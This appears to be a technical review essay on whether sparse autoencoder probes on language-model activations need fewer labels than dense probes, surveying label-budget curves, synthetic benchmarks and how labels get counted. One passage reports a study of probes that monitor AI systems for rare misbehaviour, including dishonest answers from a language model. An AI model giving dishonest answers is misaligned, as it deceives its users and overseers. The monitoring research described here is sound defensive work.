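Many more labels may be needed when a concept depends on several latents. There are about $2^{180}$ ways to choose 16 latents out of 16,384, so identifying one exact set takes about 180 bits. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so this takes at least 180 labels, even before fitting weights to the chosen latents. In practice, a probe can do well with a set that is only roughly right. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 latents for some of their SAE probes, choosing those whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. This is much easier than searching all the sets, but it can miss latents that are useful only in combination.

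A dense probe is a linear classifier that uses every entry of the activation instead of choosing from a short list. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 entries, so a dense probe can fit any labeling of up to 3,585 points in general position (with no special alignment, such as three on a line). With 20 or even 2,000 labels, it can fit random labels as perfectly as real ones, so a perfect fit to the training examples is no evidence that the probe has learned to detect baseball.

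### How the dictionary can fall short

The count depends on a latent matching the concept. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data made from known features to test whether SAEs find such latents. They trained each method on some combinations of features and tested it on others, to see whether it had isolated the relevant feature or relied on one that usually appeared with it.

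Solving for the active features separately for each input, using the true dictionary, let a classifier reach about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the dense activations. The SAEs' learned decoder directions were often far from the true ones.

An SAE's encoder might also be at fault, since it has to find the active features in a single pass and can lose information. Barin-Pacela and colleagues checked this by keeping the SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with the slower method that had worked well with the true dictionary. The change made little difference, so in their data, at least, the wrong directions in the dictionary seem to be the main problem.

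Information lost in encoding still limits a dictionary. Latents are computed from the activations, so they cannot add information about the text. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough classifier, the activations must therefore do at least as well as the latents.

A linear probe is not that flexible, however, which may give dictionaries a second advantage. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method, but about 20,000 with a linear one. A good dictionary could therefore beat a dense probe even when labels are plentiful. With up to 500 features, a classical dictionary-learning method did so, reaching an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations against the probe's 0.83.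 With many more features, it no longer learned the right directions and did worse than the probe.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the differences were small. Accuracy averaged over eight text-classification datasets was 95.8% for the classical dictionary, 95.6% for a dense probe and 94.6% for an SAE. These tests did not involve new combinations, where the synthetic experiments showed the largest benefit.

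A latent can also match the labels without matching the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a ROC AUC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, its ROC AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase, a failure that no number of English labels could have revealed.

In other cases, the dictionary splits a concept across latents. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to pick out politicians among historical figures. They started with eight latents, tried removing the less relevant ones, and concluded that the task needed all eight. Needing more latents raises the number of labels required.

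Real latents are also correlated. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for baseball and another for sport in general. The sport latent is active on every baseball text, so only a negative example about another sport can rule it out. If one negative text in twenty is about another sport, there is a 60% chance that ten negative examples won't rule it out. But choosing it would lower measured performance only slightly, since it would be wrong on only 5% of the negative test texts. Correlation like this makes the right latent harder to identify, but it may barely affect the curve. This fits Lachapelle and colleagues' finding that L1 regression learned quickly from the true features even though neighboring features had a correlation of 0.9.

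Correlation probably causes more problems earlier, during SAE training. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that often occur together, which leaves no latent that represents baseball alone.

### Dense probes may also learn quickly

Even a good dictionary shows an advantage only if competing methods need more labels. In Ng's worst case, a dense probe with 144 labels and thousands of input dimensions should do little better than guessing, but on AxBench it had a mean ROC AUC of 0.940. Real activations are clearly much easier for dense probes to learn from than the worst case.

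One likely reason is that activations vary mostly along a few directions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components account for 40% to 90% of the variance in six language models whose activations have about 5,000 dimensions. These directions can also be informative about a concept, though high variance doesn't guarantee it. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), limiting difference-in-means to the first 64 principal components changed its ROC AUC by less than one percentage point. That result covers a single concept, whether a question is rhetorical, and may not hold for rarer or subtler ones.

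L2 regularization penalizes large weights. A probe needs large weights to use a direction with little variation, so the fit relies mainly on directions with more variation. A probe with 3,584 weights may then behave more like one with a few dozen.

Ng anticipated part of this, noting that support vector machines can work well in very high dimensions if the gap between the classes is large relative to the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant inputs cause trouble by increasing that spread, and inputs that hardly vary add little to it.

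Difference-in-means can learn quickly for a different reason. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, describe a theory of classifiers that average a few examples of each class and assign a new example to the nearer average. If the two classes have equal spread, and the direction between their centers doesn't overlap with the directions in which examples vary, their formula for the signal-to-noise ratio simplifies to

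$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{S}{2}\sqrt{mD}$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples per class, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which a class varies. $S$ is the squared distance between the two class centers divided by the mean squared distance of an example from its own class center. The error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR.

For instance, if $S$ is 0.4 and $D$ is 50, two examples per class (four labels in total) give an SNR of 2 and an error rate of 2.3%. That is a good detector, whereas the idealized dictionary still performed at chance with four labels. If $D$ is 5 instead, the error rate is 26%. More dimensions help because the errors in the two averages then point in many directions, and little of the variation in a new example lines up with them.

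This is the reverse of the argument about regularized probes, which benefit when activations vary in few directions. The same activations may not favor both methods, and difference-in-means needs well-separated centers if $D$ is small. Any overlap that the simplified formula ignores also leaves some error that no number of examples can remove. The full theory predicted error rates well for one, two and five examples per class, but the tests used an image-recognition network and recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. For language models, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) states its finding in its title, and measured label-budget curves provide a more direct comparison.

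All this suggests that even a perfect dictionary might offer little. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose own results were disappointing for SAEs, note that a basis of the model's true features might also offer "only a mild inductive bias advantage over traditional linear probing". An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others, in this case for those that use few features. Kantamneni and colleagues recommend testing this possibility on models whose true features are known.

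### A test with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a suitable test bed, although its purpose is to compare kinds of SAE. It generates synthetic 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features, of which about 34 are active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Each feature has a fixed direction, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant, which is the kind of data SAEs are meant for.

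The SAEs still did worse than dense probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and measured how well its activity tracked that feature. The best type of SAE had a mean F1 of about 0.88, while dense probes reached 0.974. The probes also had a mean ROC AUC of 0.9999, so superposition did not stop a linear method from detecting these features almost perfectly.

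Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to a real limitation of current SAEs. That limitation probably explains part of the gap, but the comparison was far from equal. The probes were trained on about 1.6 million labeled activations, and each had a decision threshold tuned to maximize its F1. The SAEs were trained without labels, and their latents counted as active whenever they were above zero. The two averages also cover different sets of features, because the probes were tested on the 4,096 most common ones. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they could not give each feature its own latent. This was deliberate, because language models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents.

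The result therefore belongs at the high-label end of a label-budget curve, where nobody expected a dictionary to have an advantage. It doesn't show how the methods would compare with 16 labels.

The same synthetic data could answer this. The experimenter would plot curves for three kinds of input, namely the dense activations, the SAE's latents and the true features, using the same labeled examples for each. At any budget, the SAE's lead over the dense activations splits into two parts:

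$$a_{\text{SAE}} - a_{\text{dense}} = (a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{dense}}) - (a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{SAE}})$$

The first part is the benefit of a perfect dictionary, and the second is how much worse an imperfect one does. Experiments on language models can measure only the difference between the two, because the true features are unknown. If an SAE underperforms in these experiments, either its dictionary is bad or even a good one would not have helped.

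If the true features had a large lead at small label budgets, the theoretical argument would hold up, and better SAEs would be worth pursuing to save labels. If the lead were small, Kantamneni and colleagues' concession would be correct for this kind of data, and better SAEs could not do much to improve sample efficiency.

The result would depend heavily on the choice of concepts. If each concept were one of the 16,384 features, one input would already match it exactly, and the true features would almost certainly do best within a couple of dozen labels. A fairer test would include concepts that combine several features, such as whether any of eight features is active, and would show how quickly the true features' lead shrinks as the number of combined features grows.

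The synthetic data might still exaggerate the dictionary's advantage. Its features have random directions, so the variance of its activations is probably spread over far more dimensions than in a language model, and L2-regularized probes may learn more slowly as a result. The experimenter could check this by generating activations that vary mostly along a few dozen directions and testing whether the dictionary still has an advantage.

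## What measured label-budget curves show

In theory, dictionaries could have either a large advantage at small label budgets or almost none. The largest set of measured curves, covering 113 datasets, shows no average advantage at any budget from 2 to 1,024 labels. The team that measured these curves had first got a more promising result, and a few other experiments still favor SAEs. Vision researchers had a similar disagreement some years earlier.

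### The same question in vision

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* tested six methods for training a model to compress an image into ten numbers and rebuild the image from them. Each method pushes the model toward disentanglement, where each number represents one factor of variation in the images. The study trained each method on seven image datasets, at six strengths of that push and with 50 random seeds, which produced more than 12,000 models. It then trained logistic regression and decision-tree classifiers to recover the true factors from the ten numbers. The classifiers did not reliably need fewer examples when the model was more disentangled, as measured by the ratio of their accuracy with few examples to their accuracy with many.

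This is weaker evidence against dictionaries than it may seem, because the methods did not reliably produce disentangled models. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. There was also little room to save labels, since 100 examples are already a fair number for fitting weights on ten inputs.

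On a harder task, by contrast, neural networks with more disentangled inputs tended to be more accurate early in training. For the 2019 paper *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues trained 360 similar models, then trained 3,600 networks to use the models' outputs to solve puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One to three factors, such as color, stay the same along every row, and the network has to work out which ones and pick the missing picture from six candidates.

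Even the early comparisons came after training on many labels. Training used batches of 32 new puzzles, and the first comparison came after 1,000 batches, or 32,000 labeled puzzles. The strong correlation lasted until about 640,000 puzzles and had faded by 3.2 million. Because 32,000 is already about 30 times the largest budget in the 113-dataset study, the result is not evidence about learning from 4 or 16 labels.

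Francesco Locatello and Olivier Bachem worked on both vision studies, and the second team described its results as complementary to the first study's. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment on one of the image datasets and again found a benefit only at the smaller sample sizes. The longer version of the first study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, concludes that more disentanglement does not necessarily reduce the number of examples needed, which is a softer conclusion than the original's.

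The difference most likely comes from the task. Comparing pictures factor by factor should be much easier when each factor has its own number, while recovering one factor may require only a weighted sum. Detecting whether a text mentions baseball seems more like recovering one factor, the task where disentanglement helped least.

### A hopeful first result

In 2024, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and two colleagues tested SAE probes on more than 60 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. They trained on balanced sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, chose each method's settings by cross-validation on those examples, and tested on 300 other examples.

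Their SAE probe was logistic regression on the 100 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes. They compared it with the best of five ordinary methods applied to the original activations: logistic regression on the full vector, logistic regression on its principal components, a nearest-neighbor classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The SAE probe won 27% of the comparisons overall, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. The team took this as a sign that SAE probes were worth having when labels are scarce.

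Even at the small budgets, the SAE probe won only about a third of the time. Both its wins and its losses were largest there. The probe would still be useful if a practitioner could tell in advance which tasks it would win, but otherwise choosing it would usually bring no improvement.

### The quiver of arrows

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published a larger version of the study that tested this. It uses 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays baseball. The 20 label budgets range from 2 to 1,024 labels, spaced logarithmically, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

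The "quiver of arrows" test measures how much a practitioner gains from adding SAE probes to the other methods they could use. Each method is an arrow, and the quiver is the full set of methods.

For each dataset and budget, they first trained the five ordinary methods, trying ten settings for each, and gave every method a validation score based only on the labels in the budget. They picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. Then they added the SAE probes, picked again by validation score, and recorded the test score of the new choice. If $B$ is the set of ordinary methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

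$$\Delta = \text{test}(p_{B \cup S}) - \text{test}(p_B), \qquad p_M = \arg\max_{p \in M}\ \text{val}(p)$$

When the best validation score still belongs to an ordinary method, the choice stays the same and the gain is exactly zero.

These invented scores for a baseball detector with 16 labels show why it matters how one picks the winner:

| Method | Validation ROC AUC | Test ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
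| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Principal components | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SAE probe, 128 latents | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| SAE probe, 16 latents | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Without SAE probes, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.88 on the test. With them, they pick the probe with 128 latents and get 0.86, so the gain is −0.02. Comparing the best test scores instead would put SAEs ahead, 0.91 to 0.89, but a practitioner with only 16 labels can't know that the probe with 16 latents is the better choice.

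Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance on the real datasets at any of the 20 budgets. With 1,024 labels, or all available labels in smaller datasets, validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues got the same overall result with a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

With three labels or fewer, the validation score is the score on the training examples, and nearly any classifier can rank one positive example above one negative. Most methods therefore tied at a perfect 1.0 at the smallest budgets, and the team broke ties in favor of an SAE probe. This makes the quiver test at those budgets close to a direct comparison between that SAE probe and an ordinary method. The lack of an average gain suggests that SAE probes are no better than their rivals with a handful of labels, where the argument for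 dictionaries seemed most promising.

The test could also be slightly unfair to SAEs. It included six SAE probes, combining three dictionary sizes with either 16 or 128 latents, and each extra probe is another chance for a lucky validation score to displace a better method. This probably doesn't explain the result, because logistic regression still did better on average in direct comparisons without the quiver.

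An average gain of zero could combine real gains on some concepts with losses on others. In the 2024 analysis, the SAE probe tended to do better when a single latent could perform the task, as the counting argument predicts. A practitioner could therefore use an SAE probe only when the dictionary has a latent for the concept. However, checking for one requires either labels or trust in the automatic descriptions, which were a poor guide on AxBench.

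Many of the 113 datasets are also similar to each other. In twenty-one of them, the task is to detect whether a text contains a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which reuses 113 tasks with the same probing procedure, groups them into only 60 families of concepts and resamples whole families when it computes intervals. Doing the same for the quiver test would probably widen its intervals somewhat, but the average advantage would still be about zero.

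### Why the early wins disappeared

Small training sets make scores vary a lot, and picking the winner afterward turns that variation into apparent gains. Suppose that an SAE probe and a dense probe are equally good on average, and that their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The higher of the two scores will then exceed their shared average by

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.028$$

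on average. Having both probes available thus seems to add almost 0.03 to the ROC AUC. But a practitioner who cannot tell which probe will score higher gets none of it.

The test sets also add noise. With 300 test examples, half of them positive, a true ROC AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.026. Many of the wins in the 2024 analysis could have been smaller than this standard error.

In a later post about the reversal, Kantamneni and Engels recall that SAE probes' wins on some very noisy datasets excited them at first. These wins came from taking the best test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably find the better method, and they concluded that the wins had probably been luck. The 2024 analysis also picked the best ordinary method by test score, which gave the SAE probe a stronger baseline to beat, but it was a mistake to treat wins that nobody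 could have predicted as a reason to use SAE probes.

Weak baselines were the other problem, most clearly in the multi-token experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues normally gave every probe only the activations at the last token, where the model has already processed the whole text. Those activations may not retain all the information in the text, though, and an earlier Anthropic experiment had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token. That experiment took the maximum of each latent over all tokens, and made its baseline by doing the same with each entry of the original activations.

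Taking the maximum makes sense for a latent, since a high value anywhere in the text may mean the concept is present, but much less sense for a single entry of the activation vector, which rarely has a meaning of its own. The Anthropic comparison, which used one dataset, may therefore have tested the SAE probe against a weak baseline.

When Kantamneni and colleagues let their SAE probes take the maximum over tokens, the share of datasets on which they beat the last-token baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a stronger baseline that could also use the whole text. It learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

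$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}$$

where $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The vector $v$ works like the weights of an ordinary dense probe, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. For a baseball detector, $q$ might put most of the weight on the word "pitcher". Once both sides could choose between the last token and the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

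Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the extra tokens, not the dictionary. Some of it may be real, since 8.7% is still four times the original rate. But these percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, and the difference between one win and four could easily be chance.

The results were similar with wrong labels. When the larger study flipped up to half of the training labels, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on average. The 2024 analysis had found the largest advantage for SAE probes in this setting, where a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have trouble fitting labels that make no sense.

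In one example that held up, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and treated the majority vote as the truth. The vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent was right more often than an SAE probe with 128 latents, and both did considerably better than logistic regression.

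This shows that the latent had not absorbed CoLA's mistakes, which it could hardly do with so little to fit. But all three classifiers had about the same accuracy on all 1,000 sentences, so if the latent did better on the mislabeled quarter, it must have done worse on the rest. An SAE could help find suspicious labels this way, but the example doesn't show that it produces a better detector of grammatical sentences.

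The negative result is more credible because Kantamneni and Engels had wanted SAEs to beat the baselines. They say that promising results repeatedly disappeared during the project once they had worked hard enough on a baseline.

Better SAEs might still change these results, but progress has been slow by this measure. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* tried a new training objective on a small language model, Pythia-160M. With five latents per probe, the new SAE's ROC AUC was 0.001 to 0.007 lower than a standard SAE's for all ten probe seeds.

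### Other curves

One study that varied the amount of training data did find SAEs ahead. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect toxic text in several languages, using 10% to 100% of the training data. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the total was above 1. Logistic regression on these binary values reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a dense probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for a probe on a few selected latents.

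The dense probe used only the last token, however, while the latents came from the whole text. The same kind of mismatch made SAE probes look good in the multi-token experiment. If a dictionary reduces the number of labels needed, its lead should be largest when labels are scarcest, but in the reported ranges SAEs are ahead at all the training fractions. That pattern would be easier to explain if the latents carried more information about the text.

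The mismatch may not fully explain the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing it to pooling (combining information across tokens) alone, because the two studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. They propose an experiment that fixes the model, layer, data split, and label and tuning budgets while varying the pooling and the choice of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tried turning latents into yes-or-no values, which made their pooled SAE probes worse. This was not an exact replication, because they took each latent's maximum, while Gallifant and colleagues took its sum.

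More recent work mostly uses label-budget curves to study different but related questions. Wang and colleagues compare SAEs with one another. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* is about monitoring AI systems for rare misbehavior, where positive examples are scarce but negative ones are plentiful. It plots ROC AUC against the number of positive examples for two tasks, detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers from a language model.

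With 1 to 10 positives, training on all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised the ROC AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the improvements were 0.000 and 0.007. The spam probes had 1,750 negatives, so the comparison for spam with 1 to 10 positives is between at most 20 labels and more than 1,750. It shows that easily obtained negatives are useful, but it would look quite different plotted against the total label budget.

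These improvements are averages over the five best probes, so they do not show whether SAE probes beat dense ones. Larger models needed fewer positive examples, with some exceptions. If this trend continues, ordinary probes will need fewer labels, leaving even fewer for dictionaries to save.

The second finding is more favorable to SAEs. Doubling the number of positives with spam emails that a language model wrote based on the real ones helped about as much as doubling the real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many hurt performance on average, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style. The SAE probes kept improving, but a probe that compares each text with the two class averages, a close relative of difference-in-means, got much worse. SAE probes may therefore be better at learning from repetitive machine-written examples, which would matter to anyone who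 uses such examples to reduce labeling.

### Transfer to new data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) provides some support for this. In it, the interpretability company reports on a commercial system it built to detect personal information in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese technology firm Rakuten. The detector has to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in English and Japanese. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on machine-written messages and tested it on real ones.

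Goodfire measured recall, the share of true cases that a detector finds, because missing personal information was the most serious kind of error. On real messages, the SAE probe had the highest recall of all the probes. Dense probes lost much more performance than the SAE probe between synthetic and real messages. Probes that learn how much weight to give each token did better than dense probes but worse than the SAE probe, even after extensive tuning. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probe.

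This is probably the best evidence that SAE probes can be useful in practice, but there are reasons for caution besides Goodfire's commercial interest in the result. DeBERTa, a small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same synthetic data, matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right words and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire's report also does not plot performance against the number of training examples, so it shows better transfer but not better sample efficiency.

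Goodfire's researchers were surprised by the result and suggest several reasons why it differs from that of the 113-dataset study. Their data shifted more between training and testing, their dictionary was smaller relative to the model's activations, and their probes classified single tokens instead of whole texts. Language may be especially important, because on English-only synthetic data the dense probe did better than the SAE probe, which agrees with the earlier work.

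The SAE's training data may also matter. Kantamneni and colleagues tested transfer on eight datasets, three of them with test texts in another language, and logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe. One cause was that the "living room" latent did not activate on the phrase in French. Goodfire trained its SAE on both English and Japanese text, which may have given it latents that work in both languages.

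Results on a more abstract concept are mixed for both kinds of probe. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They used 2,000 training examples from SQuAD, in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. On other SQuAD questions, accuracy was about 0.8 for the best single latents and about 0.9 for a dense probe.

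They then tested the same latents and probe on four other kinds of question. Several latents and the dense probe distinguished solvable equations from ones with an unknown variable. On a dataset similar to SQuAD, a few latents matched the dense probe. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Some did fairly well on questions about whether the model could correctly give a celebrity's age, where the dense probe did badly. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single latent on the new questions.

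Heindrich and colleagues also found that an earlier layer had good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but training on SQuAD had not picked them out. They see this as a failure of the search and a sign that SAEs have unused potential. That may be too generous, because some of the dictionary's roughly 131,000 latents are likely to look good on any new dataset by chance, the same problem as in picking winners by test score. Finding them also requires labels from that dataset.

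The idea is easy to test with a label-budget curve, however. The experimenter would start with the latents and the dense probe from SQuAD, then reveal 4, 16 or 64 labeled examples of the new kind of question. One method would use these examples to pick a different latent, and the other to retrain the dense probe. If the dictionary already contains good latents for the new questions, picking a different latent should restore performance with fewer new labels than retraining the probe.

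## What has to be counted as a label

Two researchers can report the same budget of 16 labels after using very different amounts of help. One might fit a probe for baseball on 16 texts but choose its settings with 500 others. The other might have a language model write thousands of extra examples. Their curves would not be comparable, even with the same numbers on the horizontal axis.

The count starts with the examples a detector learns from. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept its own positive texts, but its negatives don't depend on the concept. They are ordinary answers from Gemma, which work as negatives because most concepts rarely appear by chance. The negatives belong in the total because the detector learns from them too, but it helps to report them separately, since only the positives take new work for each concept.

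### Validation labels

The best-known warning about hidden labels came from research on prompting. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguished two practices that were both called few-shot learning. In tuned few-shot learning, a model learns from a few examples, but researchers choose its prompt and settings using a large validation set. In true few-shot learning, researchers must make those choices using only the few examples.

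To measure the difference, they gave nine language models five examples of a kind of fact, such as people's birthplaces, and asked for more. For each of the 41 kinds of fact, they chose among about 12 candidate prompts using only the five examples, either by cross-validation or by online code length, the measure Voita and Titov had used for probes. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones. For the largest model, GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. With smaller models, using 40 examples instead of 5 gave no clear improvement.

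Training settings were no easier to choose. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, learned each task from 32 examples. It averaged 77.2 across eight language tasks with the best of 16 combinations of settings, chosen using validation labels. Choosing by cross-validation on the 32 examples instead gave 73.0, slightly worse than the 73.9 expected from a random choice. That score put ADAPET behind two older methods it had appeared to beat, which had published scores of 74.1 and 76.8. Perez and colleagues suspect that validation labels also helped the older methods, so the true ranking is unclear.

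They recommend counting every example that informs any decision about the method, as the label budget does. If $D$ stands for a set of labeled examples, the budget is

$$n = |D_{\text{fit}} \cup D_{\text{select}} \cup D_{\text{tune}}|$$

Taking the union means each example counts once, no matter how often the researcher reuses it. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) likewise recommends using only the training examples to select settings.

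Many researchers still don't count the labels they use to choose a method's settings. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) lists several methods for adapting image models whose settings were chosen using the test set. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a milder case. Its method learns from one to 16 labeled images per class, but uses additional labeled validation images to decide how much weight to give each layer of an image model. On a set of satellite photographs, the version trained on four images per class used 540 validation images per class and beat a simpler baseline by 5.3 or 6.7 points, depending on the image model. With one validation image per class, it fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 trials.

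Four validation images per class were enough for gains of 3.3 and 4.9 points on the satellite photographs, but they brought the total to eight labels per class. The baseline could have trained on those extra four images. Across all 11 datasets, going from four training images per class to eight raised the baseline's accuracy by about 3 points. This comparison is rough, since the satellite photographs are only one of the 11, but it suggests that much of the gain would disappear if the baseline trained on all eight labels.

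Tuning with only the labels in the budget can also work well. In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that blend two vectors for each class, one from its name and one from the average of its labeled images. They set the blending ratio by leaving out one labeled image at a time, and came within 0.9 points of the accuracy from tuning on the test set. Two linear probes that need no validation set beat even the test-tuned blend, by an average of 1.9 and 1.5 points. A single ratio is probably easier to set than a prompt, because nearby ratios give similar results and similar prompts may not.

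### Picking a layer, a latent or a strength

A method can depend on labels even if it isn't trained on them. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes a system that adapts to tissue images without labels, but whose settings and final version are chosen using a labeled validation set. Similarly, picking SAE-A's latent takes all 144 labels, so SAE-A belongs at 144 on the curve.

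Choosing a layer is a smaller decision, but it can matter as much. On the larger Gemma model, ReFT-r1, a supervised method that Wu and colleagues introduced, had a ROC AUC of 0.966 at layer 20 and 0.869 at layer 31. The dense probe did slightly better at layer 31 than at layer 20. Choosing each method's layer by its test score would use the test labels and help some methods much more than others. Choosing the layer on different concepts uses no labels from the test concept.

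Steering also uses labels that are easy to overlook. To choose a steering strength for each concept, AxBench tries 14 strengths on five instructions and has a language model grade the results. This adds 70 graded texts per concept to the 144 labels. Even a latent picked by its description, which uses no labels for detection, needs these grades for steering.

Researchers can avoid some of this labeling by borrowing labels from other concepts, as *METASTEER* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) does, but they then need to count the borrowed labels separately.

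### What a description is worth

Automatic descriptions of latents need no labels, but they take a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues point out that in AxBench, SAEs rely on a language model to describe latents, and supervised methods rely on one to write examples. It would be inconsistent for a label budget to count the examples but not the descriptions.

AxBench also makes finding a latent easier than usual. Each test concept is the description of a particular latent, so the matching latent is already known. With a new concept, someone has to choose among several latents with plausible descriptions, and testing them on labeled texts would use up some of the label budget.

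The description of the concept itself is another kind of supervision. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, estimated its value in labels. They trained a language model on the same tasks in two ways. One added an ordinary classifier on top of the model. The other turned each example into a question with a blank for the answer, so that the wording told the model what the task was. If $n(\tau)$ is the number of labels needed to reach a score of $\tau$, the average advantage of the prompt is

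$$\frac{1}{\tau_2-\tau_1}\int_{\tau_1}^{\tau_2}\bigl(n_{\text{plain}}(\tau)-n_{\text{prompt}}(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ bound the range of scores that both versions reached. This is the average horizontal distance between the two label-budget curves.

The prompt was worth about 280 labels for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 750 for yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 3,500 on a larger dataset of sentence pairs. Its value was negative for deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. These figures leave out the 50 to 500 development examples that Le Scao and Rush set aside for each SuperGLUE task, so they too undercount the labels used.

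Some of the benefit came from the question's format rather than its meaning. When Le Scao and Rush replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, the benefit on their smallest dataset fell from 90 labels to 12, but on the largest it hardly changed.

Descriptions matter most when the name of a concept is uninformative. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested commercial models that sort texts into a list of named options. For one model, adding a one-line description of each option raised accuracy by 25 points when the options had invented names, but made no real difference when the names were clear. A concept named "mentions baseball" hardly needs a description, while a company's private category might be meaningless without one. Because a description isn't equivalent to any fixed number of labels, the experimenter should list descriptions separately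 and give the same text to every method that can use it.

### Examples written by a language model

Each labeled example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 for one concept cost under a cent and those for all 500 concepts cost under $5. At that price, a method gains little by needing fewer labels.

Cheap examples can have systematic flaws, though. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote AxBench's positive texts, while Gemma wrote the training negatives. The positives for a concept also come from one genre (prose, code or mathematics), while the negatives come from all three. A detector can therefore do fairly well by recognizing which model wrote a text or which genre it belongs to. Wu and colleagues think the bag-of-words classifier scores well because of such statistical quirks. The test set includes some hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, but most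 of its negatives are easy.

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) go a step further and let an AI agent write the examples when it needs a detector. Their agent, also based on GPT-4o mini, has tools for computing activations and doing arithmetic with them. To detect a concept, it follows these steps:

1. It writes 25 pairs of short sentences. The two sentences in a pair are as similar as possible, but only one shows the concept. For gender, a pair might differ only in "she" and "he".
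2. It marks the word that makes the difference and computes Gemma's activations at that word.
3. It computes the difference-in-means direction from these activations and scales it to length one, giving $d$.
4. It scores a new text by its highest token score, $\max_t h_t \cdot d$.

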